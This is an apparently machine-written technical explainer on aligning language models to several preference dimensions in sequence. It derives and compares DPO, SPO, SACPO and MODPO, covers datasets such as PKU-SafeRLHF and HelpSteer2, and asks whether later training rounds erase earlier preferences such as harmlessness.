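# Aligning language models to several human preferences in sequence, and whether later training erodes earlier preferences

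## Preference dimensions, direct preference optimization and what counts as forgetting

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers usually turn one into an assistant in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which gives it general knowledge and fluency. They then fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. Researchers call the result the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model and often write it as π0. In preference training, which comes next, people, or another language model in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to make responses like the preferred one more probable.

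Whether one response is better than another usually depends on several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, coherence and brevity. Annotators can compare responses on each quality separately, and a quality judged this way is called a preference dimension. A model can be trained on several dimensions in sequence, for example on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, but the later round may undo part of what the earlier one achieved. Some researchers have designed methods to prevent this, and others have measured how much erosion occurs without such methods.

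### One pair of responses, two rankings

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict with two responses to the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B follows the instruction more fully and is better structured. B ranks higher on helpfulness and A on harmlessness. Two responses form a conflict pair when their order on one dimension is the reverse of their order on another.

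The opposite rankings follow from how the annotation rules define the two words. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines helpfulness only by how well a response addresses the prompt, regardless of any harm it might do. Accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine therefore count as both helpful and extremely harmful. Preferences can also conflict when the request is not dangerous. *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two summaries of one text, where the shorter is better for brevity and the longer for information.

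Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in data as well as in examples. Models they trained to predict human judgments of mainly one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing useful about the other quality would have scored near chance, so these models had learned patterns that made their predictions wrong more often than right.

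### From comparisons to a training loss

The usual statistical treatment of paired comparisons goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

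The sign ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

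In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the comparisons. They then train the language model, π, to produce text that scores well, with a limit on how far it may move:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and E is the average over training prompts and the responses that π generates for them. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the responses of π, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for limiting the divergence. A reward model is accurate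 only on text similar to its training data, and without a limit the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Reinforcement learning of this kind is costly, since the model has to generate text throughout training and a reward model has to score it. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to do without both. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the fact that the limited objective has an exact solution:

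π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model for a reward r takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to estimate in practice. But the equation can also run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

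r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that the language model can minimise directly:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

In this formula, π_θ is the model being trained, with adjustable weights θ, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and E is now the average over a fixed set of labelled pairs. The quantity β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward. A trained model and its reference model define it without a separate reward model, and it differs from a true reward only by the constant for each prompt.

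The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from its reference to fit the same labels. At the start of training π_θ and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted preference rises from 50% to only about 53% at β = 0.1, the value Lou and colleagues use. It rises to about 60% at β = 0.3, the value used in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026). Each training step pushes up the preferred response and pushes down the rejected one, and the push is strongest on the pairs that the implicit reward orders most wrongly.

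The KL limit enters this loss implicitly, through the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025), so the choice of reference is important when training runs in several rounds. Bhandari and colleagues use the model as it stood at the start of each round, so the model produced by round one, π1, becomes the reference for round two. The round-two loss then contains the new labels and π1, but no labels from the earlier dimension.

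### The choices when there are several dimensions

The simplest course is to merge the dimensions, either by asking annotators for one overall verdict or by combining separate labels with a rule, and to run DPO once. Lou and colleagues object that the outcome then depends heavily on how each annotator weighs one quality against another. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues report that annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give a single verdict. Separate labels may not always improve agreement, however. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% and 60.91% with separate labels for the larger release of the BeaverTails data, close to the 61.65% for single verdicts in *Safe RLHF*. A more dependable objection is that a merged label fixes the trade-off during annotation, so a developer who later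 wants a different balance has to go back to the annotators.

Safe RLHF trains a separate model for each dimension. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and from a yes-or-no safety label on each response, so that costs above zero mark harmful text and costs below zero mark safe text. Training then maximises the average reward on condition that the average cost plus a safety setting, d, does not exceed zero. Dai and colleagues handle this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost that rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it. Every training step uses both dimensions, so the language model is never trained on one alone, which could erode the other.

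Using several reward models complicates training. Lou and colleagues call fine-tuning with even one notoriously challenging and argue that several make it worse. The safety condition also limits only the average across responses. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every response, but reinforcement learning could not easily enforce one, so some responses can be harmful even when the average meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy even the average limit.

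A developer can also train one copy of the model on each dimension and average the copies' weights, as Ramé and colleagues do in Rewarded soups. The developer can train the copies in parallel and change each copy's share of the average afterwards without further training. Lou and colleagues doubt that this works when the dimensions conflict. They suggest that refusing is a simpler pattern than helping, so the copy trained for harmlessness may come to dominate the average.

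The arguments for training in sequence are mostly practical. Bhandari and colleagues observe that preference data for different objectives come from different annotation projects, and that developers need to add an objective without retraining from scratch. Training in sequence lets them start from the model they already have. With DPO, each round is also an ordinary classification problem with a single loss, and needs no reward model in memory. In return, the developer has to choose an order and risks the last round overriding earlier preferences. Plain sequential DPO has no specific mechanism for reducing that risk, but Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO), the method of Lou and colleagues, adds a loss term built from the implicit rewards of earlier rounds.

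### Four datasets

A later round of training can directly contradict an earlier one if the same two responses are labelled on both dimensions. On a conflict pair, where the labels disagree, the later round trains the model to prefer the response it was earlier trained to reject. If the dimensions use different prompts, later training can erode the earlier preference only indirectly.

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset with shared pairs. Lou and colleagues train on an early version with 26.9k pairs and cite *BeaverTails* for it. *BeaverTails* describes a scheme in which annotators first decided whether a response was safe under 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Under this scheme, a harmless response always ranks above a harmful one. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe the later and larger version,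 which has 19 categories of harm and labels produced jointly by people and AI systems. Bhandari and colleagues use this version but report no exactly flipped labels in the subsets they drew from it, so their experiments do not contain the direct contradiction of the serial-killer example, even though the dataset's design allows it.

HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues, instead collects preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. For helpfulness, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and chose the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the dataset then treats as the rejected one. Bhandari and colleagues found no flipped pairs between the two parts, but only 0.86% of prompts overlapped. Flipped pairs therefore had few chances to occur, and their absence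 is little evidence about whether the two qualities conflict.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate every response in *HelpSteer2* from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. A model trained on helpfulness and then on correctness therefore learns nearly the same preference twice, so keeping the earlier preference is a weak test of any method. Bhandari and colleagues instead chose verbosity and coherence. For each dimension, they kept only pairs of responses whose ratings differed by at least one point, so the two training sets draw on the same responses but may contain different pairs.

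UltraFeedback also rates each response on several dimensions, including instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Its ratings are AI feedback, so a model trained on them learns a language model's estimate of human preference. Wang and colleagues list it among the datasets made with proprietary models such as GPT-4. Bhandari and colleagues picked instruction-following and honesty as two dimensions that should be compatible.

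| Dataset | Size | Dimensions | Do the dimensions share prompts and responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024 version) | 44.6k prompts, 166.8k preference records | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Yes, with both labels on the same pairs |
| HH-RLHF (base part) | 44k helpfulness and 42k harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Almost never |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Yes, though pairs with equal ratings drop out |
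| UltraFeedback (as Bhandari and colleagues use it) | 7,000 training pairs per dimension | Instruction-following, honesty | Ratings cover the same responses; researchers select pairs for each dimension |

### Measuring what a later round takes away

The amount a model forgets is M₁(π1) − M₁(π2), where M₁ measures performance on the first dimension, π1 is the model after the first round and π2 is the model after the second. A negative value means that the later round improved performance on the first dimension. Suppose the SFT model scores 0 on helpfulness, then 10 after the helpfulness round and 6 after the harmlessness round. The final model is still more helpful than the SFT model, but it has lost four tenths of what it gained. Comparing only the final models of two methods does not measure forgetting, because the better model may have learned more in its first round rather than forgotten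 less.

Researchers use three quantities for M₁. The first is a reward-model score, which a separately trained reward model assigns to the model's responses to a set of test prompts. It is based on text the model actually produces, and it takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. But errors in the reward model affect the scores. The reward models that Dai and colleagues built for evaluation ranked 73.95% of held-out pairs correctly for helpfulness and 70.44% for harmlessness. A Bradley–Terry reward also includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so average scores from before and after a round are comparable only if the prompts are the same.

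A judged win rate is the share of prompts on which a person or a strong language model scores one model's answer above another's. Lou and colleagues have GPT-4 score each pair of answers in both orders, because language-model judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. A win rate also depends on the opponent: testing π2 against π1 on helpfulness prompts would measure forgetting directly, while testing it against another method's final model compares end results.

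The log-probability margin involves no generated text. Researchers take fixed pairs from held-out data and compute how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one. Bhandari and colleagues define

margin = β { log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_θ(y_l | x)] − log[π_base(y_w | x)/π_base(y_l | x)] }

where π_base is the model before any of their training. This is the difference between two implicit rewards, with one change from training: the reference stays at π_base in every round, which puts all rounds on a common scale. They also report the share of pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half, so that the untrained model stands at 50%. The computation gives the same answer every time, and it can show which individual pairs lost ground. Its weakness is that the responses come from a dataset. A margin can grow while both responses become less probable, provided that the rejected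 one falls faster, and neither may resemble anything the model would now write.

None of these quantities measures general knowledge or skill. Bai and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for a decline on ordinary language benchmarks after preference training. They found severe declines in small models, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved on tests without worked examples and held steady on tests with a few. On a knowledge benchmark, forgetting appears as a right answer that turns wrong, whereas a preference can weaken gradually without producing an answer that is clearly wrong. A model may stop refusing dangerous requests while still answering trivia questions as well as before. The term "alignment tax" does not always distinguish these two kinds of loss, since Lou and colleagues use it for damage that accumulates over successive rounds of preference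 training.

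## What the derivations predict about keeping earlier preferences

Lou and colleagues say that SPO's additional constraints guarantee alignment with earlier dimensions. Their derivation starts from an optimization problem that sets an explicit minimum for the earlier reward, and it ends with a loss that differs from the DPO loss by one term. The minimum does not appear in that loss, so the guarantee depends on how the derivation handles it.

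### The second round of SPO

The first round is ordinary DPO from the SFT model π0, and it produces π1. If the round succeeds completely, π1 is the best model for the first dimension's reward, R₁, at the chosen β. The second round then looks for the model π2 that solves

maximize E[R₂(x, y)]
subject to KL(π2 ‖ π1) ≤ H₀ and E[R₁(x, y)] ≥ H₁

Here R₂ is the reward for the second dimension. H₀ limits how far the model may move from π1. The average of R₁ may fall during the second round, but not below the floor H₁.

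An appendix to the first version of the paper, *SPO* (2024), solves the problem with Lagrange multipliers, which turn each constraint into a price. The price of diverging from π1 is β, and α is the value of an extra unit of R₁. Leaving out constants, the problem becomes

maximize E[αR₁(x, y) + R₂(x, y)] − β · KL(π2 ‖ π1)

This is the RLHF objective with αR₁ + R₂ as the reward and π1 as the reference model, so its solution has the same form as before:

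π2(y | x) = π1(y | x) · exp((αR₁(x, y) + R₂(x, y))/β) / Z₂(x)

This follows because, apart from a constant for each prompt, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between the candidate model and the distribution on the right-hand side. That divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

Taking logarithms and solving for R₂ gives

R₂(x, y) = β log[π2(y | x)/π1(y | x)] − αR₁(x, y) + β log Z₂(x)

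SPO has no separate model of R₁ and puts the first round's implicit reward, β log[π1(y | x)/π0(y | x)], in its place. The appendix notes that this works for any model that is optimal for R₁, whether DPO, RLHF or another technique trained it. The constants for each prompt cancel as they do in DPO, which leaves the loss for the second round:

L_SPO = −E[ log σ( βφ₂ − αβφ₁ ) ]

φ₂ = log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π1(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π1(y_l | x)]

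φ₁ = log[π1(y_w | x)/π0(y_w | x)] − log[π1(y_l | x)/π0(y_l | x)]

Here y_w is the response that annotators preferred on the second dimension. Only φ₂ changes during the round, so φ₁ is a fixed number for each pair. It measures how far the first round moved the model towards y_w and away from y_l, and should be positive when the two dimensions agree and negative on a conflict pair. Setting α = 0 removes φ₁ and leaves sequential DPO.

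Suppose β = 1 and y_w beats y_l by 2 on the second dimension but loses by 2 on the first, so φ₁ = −2. Sequential DPO fits this pair perfectly when φ₂ = 2. SPO with α = 0.5 fits it when φ₂ + 1 = 2, so φ₂ = 1 and the second round has to move the model only half as far. The added term also changes the size of each gradient step, which Lou and colleagues use to explain why the model keeps earlier preferences.

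### More than two rounds

In round n, every earlier dimension has its own floor and therefore its own multiplier. Suppose that all the multipliers equal α, and let ℓ_k = β log[πk(y | x)/πk−1(y | x)], which is β times the change that round k made to a response's log-probability. The formulas below omit constants that depend only on the prompt, because they drop out of the loss.

In the first round ℓ₁ is simply R₁. The second round trains on a mixture, so ℓ₂ equals R₂ + αR₁, and recovering R₂ means subtracting αℓ₁. The third round subtracts α times both earlier rewards:

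R₃ = ℓ₃ − αR₂ − αR₁ = ℓ₃ − αℓ₂ − α(1 − α)ℓ₁

Repeating the substitution gives the general formula:

R_n = ℓ_n − α Σ (1 − α)^(i−1) ℓ_(n−i), with i running from 1 to n − 1

The loss is again −E[log σ(R_n(x, y_w) − R_n(x, y_l))]. (Lou and colleagues print it without the logarithm, but describe it as a log probability.)

In the ideal case, SPO's final model gives more weight to the dimensions it learned earlier. Adding up the changes from all n rounds gives R_i a weight of 1 + α(n − i), so after four rounds at α = 0.1, the weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, with the oldest dimension first. The coefficients on the previous three rounds are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, starting with the most recent. They shrink because the later changes already contain some of the earlier rewards. Lou and colleagues describe a common α as treating all earlier dimensions as equally important. That is true within a single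 round, but each later round adds α to the weight of every dimension before it.

The extra terms add little computation. The loss uses the log-probabilities that each earlier model assigns to the two responses in a pair. These never change, so Lou and colleagues save them from one round to the next. Sequential DPO already needs π0's values in round one and π1's in round two, because those are its reference models, so SPO only has to keep them. Reusing the values requires the rounds to share their responses, as they do in PKU-SafeRLHF. If a later round brings new prompts, each earlier model has to process the new pairs once. The results can still be saved before training begins, so the earlier models don't have to stay in memory.

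### Where each method ends if the rewards are exact

Sequential DPO applies DPO's ideal solution twice. The first round gives π1 ∝ π0 · exp(R₁/β), where ∝ means "proportional to" and stands in for the division by Z(x). The second round multiplies π1 by a further factor, which gives

sequential DPO: π2 ∝ π0 · exp((R₁ + R₂)/β)

SPO: π2 ∝ π0 · exp(((1 + α)R₁ + R₂)/β)

In the ideal case, π1 carries R₁ into the second round at full weight even without a protective term. The result is the same model that a single round of training on R₁ + R₂ would have produced, with the same β and with π0 as the reference. In this case, SPO raises the weight on R₁ from 1 to 1 + α, a 10% increase at the α = 0.1 that Lou and colleagues use.

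Sequential DPO can reach SPO's ideal end point without the extra term. If the first round uses β/(1 + α) and the second uses β, the exponents add up to ((1 + α)R₁ + R₂)/β, as in SPO. Setting α is therefore one of several ways to shift the balance between the two rewards. If the extra term prevents forgetting better than adjusting β does, the advantage must come from differences between real training and the ideal.

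### An example with three responses

A reward can keep its full weight in the formula while the model loses everything it gained on that reward. Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The SFT model gives each the same probability, β is 1, and the two dimensions rank the responses in opposite orders:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

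After the first round the probabilities are proportional to e², e and 1. An ideal second round of sequential DPO adds R₂ to the exponents, which become 2, 2 and 2. With α = 0.5, SPO's exponents are 3, 2.5 and 2. The resulting models are:

| Model | A | B | C | Average R₁ | Average R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After round one | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 | 0.42 |
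| Sequential DPO | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SPO, α = 0.1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| SPO, α = 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| SPO, α = 0.64 | 55.4% | 29.2% | 15.4% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| SPO, α = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The first round raises the average of R₁ by 0.58, and the unprotected second round reverses the entire gain. The final model is exactly optimal for R₁ + R₂, but this sum is 2 for every response, so it doesn't favor any response over another. At α = 0.5, SPO keeps 0.32 of the 0.58. At α = 1, it keeps the full gain, but the second round then leaves the model unchanged and doesn't improve R₂.

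The effect of a given α also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the first round would raise the average of R₁ almost to its maximum of 2, and an unprotected second round would still bring it back to 1.00. SPO with α = 0.1 would end at 1.58, keeping 58% of the gain in this example, compared with 12% when β = 1. Lou and colleagues use α = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Multiplying both rewards by ten would have the same effect as dividing β by ten, so α = 0.1 does not give a fixed degree of protection.

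The example also shows a problem with measuring forgetting, because SPO can appear to forget less than sequential DPO even when both produce the same model. SPO with β = 1 and α = 0.5 ends with the same model as sequential DPO with β = 0.67 in the first round and β = 1 in the second, and that model scores 1.32 on R₁. But the lower β lets sequential DPO reach 1.75 in its first round, so it loses 0.43 in the second, while SPO loses only 0.26.

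Few pairs of real preferences are exact opposites. In the ideal case, as the weight on R₂ grows from 0 to 1, the average of R₁ changes at the rate Cov(R₁, R₂)/β, where Cov is the covariance across the current model's responses to the same prompt. If responses that are good on one dimension tend to be good on the other, the second round raises the average of both rewards. If the covariance is negative, the average of R₁ falls, and the model forgets some of the earlier preference. In the example, if R₂ had been identical to R₁, the average of R₁ would have risen from 1.58 to 1.85 without any protection. SPO changes how much the average of R₁ rises or falls.

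### A fixed α does not enforce a floor

Suppose the developer in the example wants the average of R₁ to stay at or above 1.4. Setting α = 0.5 misses this floor, and the smallest value that meets it is about 0.64. If the two rewards were identical, the correct value would be zero, because the second round would meet the floor on its own. The multiplier that solves the constrained problem depends on both rewards, on β and on the prompts, so a developer cannot know it in advance. Once the developer fixes α, H₁ plays no further part in training. The loss still favors a high R₁, but the average it reaches depends on the balance with R₂.

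Lou and colleagues recognise this and propose solving the dual problem, which means searching for the multiplier as well as the model. Under this proposal, α changes dynamically to hold earlier rewards near a chosen threshold. Their main two-dimensional experiments instead fix α at 0.1, and a separate test tries other fixed values.

A standard dual method raises α when the average of R₁ is below the floor and lowers it when the average is above, much as Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier λ. In the example, the average is 0.08 below the floor at α = 0.5. If each update adds the whole shortfall to α and then solves the second round again, α moves from 0.5 to 0.58, then to 0.61, and settles near 0.64.

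Applying this to a language model takes away some of DPO's simplicity, because the developer has to generate and score responses during training. The floor applies to responses that π2 generates, whereas the SPO loss uses only responses in a dataset. The implicit reward from π1 and π0 can provide the scores, but only up to an unknown constant for each prompt. The developer would therefore have to set the floor relative to a known model, for instance no more than a certain distance below π1's average on the same prompts.

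In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) argue against adjusting the multiplier during training. They say that evaluations of a language model are too noisy and inconsistent to base the adjustments on, and that repeated rounds of optimization take too long and make learning unstable. Their example is constrained DPO, a method from Liu and colleagues that runs DPO repeatedly while adjusting the multiplier.

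*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) approaches the same difficulty from reinforcement learning, where constrained methods maximise one objective while keeping the others above lower bounds. These methods need a numerical reward for each response, which pairwise comparisons do not supply, so the paper develops a constrained optimization algorithm that learns from a fixed set of preference data. Its lower bounds are closer to H₁ than to a fixed α because they specify a result the model should achieve.

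### SACPO reaches the joint optimum in two steps

Wachi and colleagues put the floor on the new dimension instead of the old one. Their method, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO), deals with a reward r, such as helpfulness, and a safety score g. It looks for the model that solves

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0) subject to E[g(x, y)] ≥ b

where b is the required average level of safety. Safe RLHF solves nearly the same problem by training on both qualities at once. Wachi and colleagues prove that a developer can get to the solution from a model trained only for the reward. If π_r is the ideal reward-trained model and λ* is the correct multiplier for the safety constraint, then the joint optimum π* satisfies

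π*(y | x) ∝ π_r(y | x) · exp(λ* g(x, y)/β)

This happens for the same reason that sequential DPO adds up its rewards. The factor exp((r + λ*g)/β) splits into exp(r/β), which the first step has already applied, and exp(λ*g/β), which remains for the second. In practice, the second step is DPO on safety comparisons, with the reward-trained model π_r as the reference and β/λ* in place of β, and it contains no term for the earlier reward. A smaller λ* makes β/λ* larger, which keeps the second step closer to π_r.

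The splitting works in either order, so the theorem also allows safety to come first. It depends on measuring the distance between models with the KL divergence in the direction used here, and Wachi and colleagues note that it fails for other divergences. They also assume that at least one model exceeds the safety requirement by some margin ξ, as a model that refuses every doubtful request usually would. Under this assumption, a correct λ* exists and is at most the difference in the main objective between the optimum and that safe model, divided by ξ.

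Under the assumptions of SACPO's theorem, training on two rewards in sequence causes no additional loss compared with training on both at once, but helpfulness can still fall. In the three-response example, if R₁ is helpfulness, R₂ is safety, and the required average safety is 0.68, the correct multiplier is 0.5. The jointly optimal model then has an average helpfulness of 1.32, down from 1.58 after the first round. The safety requirement makes this loss unavoidable, even when training on both rewards at once.

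### How far the SACPO bounds reach

The theorem uses the true reward, the true safety score and the correct λ*. A developer has estimates of all three, and Wachi and colleagues bound the damage that errors in them can do. They assume that the true reward and safety score are both linear functions of a shared set of features with length at most 1, and that the vectors of weights on those features have length at most B. With high probability, the error in the estimated reward of a response is then at most C · U_r(x, y), where C is a constant and U_r grows as the response becomes less like the reward data. U_g does the same for safety. With λ̂ as the developer's estimate of λ*, the total error for a response is

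Γ(x, y) = C · [U_r(x, y) + λ* U_g(x, y)] + B · |λ* − λ̂|

Let π̂ be the ideal model for the estimates, and suppose that its estimated safety meets the requirement b. Its true average safety then falls short of b by at most

C · E[ U_g(x, y) · exp(2Γ(x, y)/β) ]

where the average is over responses from π*. For the main objective, reward minus the KL penalty, π̂ falls short of π* by at most

−λ*b + E[ (C · U_r(x, y) + λ̂B) · exp(2Γ(x, y)/β) ] + β log E[ exp(Γ(x, y)/β) ]

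These bounds show which quantities matter, but they are too loose to certify a model because the errors are divided by β inside an exponential. At β = 0.1, which Wachi and colleagues use when helpfulness comes first, a total error of 0.1 multiplies the bound by e², or about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.01, which they use when safety comes first, an error of 0.1 multiplies it by almost 500 million.

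Another weakness of the bound on the main objective is that it would still equal λ*(B − b) if every estimate were perfect, even though the true shortfall would then be zero. The safety bound does shrink to zero as the estimates improve.

Both bounds compare the final model with π*, not with the reward-trained model π_r, so they do not limit how much helpfulness the safety step may remove. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum for the estimated rewards, so they cover errors in the data but not errors in optimization.

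The bounds also don't provide a way to find λ*. Wachi and colleagues recommend a practical variant, P-SACPO, which avoids searching for it during training. The developer runs the safety step once with a large λ, then averages the resulting model's weights with those of π_r and adjusts the proportions. This assumes that the averaged model behaves like one trained with an intermediate λ, which the theorem does not establish.

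### MODPO's loss is close to SPO's

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to several objectives with a method called Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO). The developer chooses a weight for each reward at the outset. For two dimensions, the objective is

maximize E[w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

Solving for R₂ in the same way as before, and using an estimate R̂₁ for the first reward, gives the loss on pairs labelled for the second dimension:

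L_MODPO = −E[ log σ( (β/w₂)Φ − (w₁/w₂)[R̂₁(x, y_w) − R̂₁(x, y_l)] ) ]

Φ = log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π0(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π0(y_l | x)]

This is the DPO loss with an extra margin for each pair. The margin depends on how the two responses compare on the first dimension. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* describes the method as theoretically equivalent to multi-objective RLHF and more efficient in practice.

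Lou and colleagues distinguish SPO from MODPO on the ground that MODPO aligns all the dimensions in one round, while SPO takes them one at a time and so makes each round easier. The losses are closer than this suggests. SPO measures change from π1 and MODPO from π0, but φ₂ = Φ − φ₁, so the expression inside SPO's loss is

βφ₂ − αβφ₁ = βΦ − (1 + α)βφ₁

If R̂₁ is the implicit reward of π1, then βφ₁ equals the difference in R̂₁ between the two responses. SPO's second-round loss is therefore MODPO's loss with w₁ = 1 + α and w₂ = 1. The two losses agree on every pair, as well as at the optimum. Sequential DPO is the case α = 0, where the weights are equal. Normalizing the weights to sum to one only rescales β.

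The remaining difference is that SPO continues training from π1, whereas a single round of MODPO starts from the SFT model, π0. The starting point does not matter if training always reaches the optimum. It may matter a great deal when the number of steps is limited, because a model that starts from π1 already has the first preference and can only lose it, while a model that starts from π0 has to learn both.

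Wachi and colleagues consider MODPO less flexible than SACPO because it requires the same training algorithm for every dimension, data whose responses bear on both reward and safety, and a model of the other reward. But MODPO's formula only requires the second dataset to have a first-dimension score for each pair, which a reward model or π1 can compute without any first-dimension labels. SPO needs the same scores, and in both methods they are only as accurate as the first model is on responses it may never have been trained on.

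### Assumptions that real training breaks

All of these results describe a model that can represent any distribution and reaches the exact minimum of its loss in every round. Lou and colleagues make two passes through the data for each dimension, training only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. A model trained this way may be unable to represent the ideal combination of two preferences, and its training may stop well before it reaches the best combination it can represent. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong et al., 2025) raises a related objection to DPO itself, that its equivalence to RLHF with an optimal reward may no longer be clear when training has unavoidable constraints.

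The derivation also assumes that the labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with enough comparisons to reveal how strongly people prefer one response. Many datasets give each pair only one label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the gap in implicit reward between the responses becomes, so the size of the implicit reward depends partly on when the developer stops training. In SPO, a longer first round can therefore enlarge φ₁ and make the same α act more strongly in the second. Wachi and colleagues mention a variant of DPO by Azar and colleagues that bounds the reward to avoid this kind of overfitting.

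The most important assumption for retention is probably that π2 keeps everything π1 learned about the first dimension. In the formula, the second round multiplies π1's probability for every possible response by a factor that depends only on the rewards, so R₁ still influences the probability of every response. In training, however, the loss compares the model with π1 only on the pairs in the second dataset. The same weights produce the responses to all other prompts, so an update can change those responses without affecting the loss. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts hardly overlap, so almost nothing in the second round directly checks the model's behaviour on the first round's prompts. SPO's extra term does not add such a check, because φ₁ also covers only the pairs in the second dataset. Forgetting could therefore occur even when the two rewards are compatible, contrary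 to what the formula predicts.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) proves, by constructing an example, that supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO can give a suboptimal result. This shows that the losses themselves can cause forgetting between training stages. Earlier proofs about sequential learning outside language models relied on quadratic losses, which are easier to analyse but less realistic. The paper concerns the conflict between example answers and preferences, so it does not establish how two preference dimensions interact.

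Wachi and colleagues used SACPO to directly check the prediction that the order of the dimensions makes no difference. They mostly obtained comparable models in either order, but some settings produced noticeable gaps, particularly when they trained for safety first and then for helpfulness with β/λ = 0.01. They suspect that the models could not represent the ideal solution well enough or that DPO did not fully optimize its loss, but they have no definitive explanation.

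## The gradient argument for retention and where it stops

The ideal optimum describes where training would end if nothing limited it. Real training stops earlier, so the size and direction of each step also affect how much of the first preference survives. Lou and colleagues analyse the gradient of SPO's second-round loss and conclude that the added term prevents significant degradation on the first dimension. The term does slow the reversal of earlier preferences compared with sequential DPO, but at their setting of α = 0.1 the effect on a single conflict pair is small.

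### What the added term does to a training step

The gradient of the second-round loss with respect to the model's weights θ is

∇L_SPO = −β E[ w · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)) ]

w = σ(−βφ₂ + αβφ₁)

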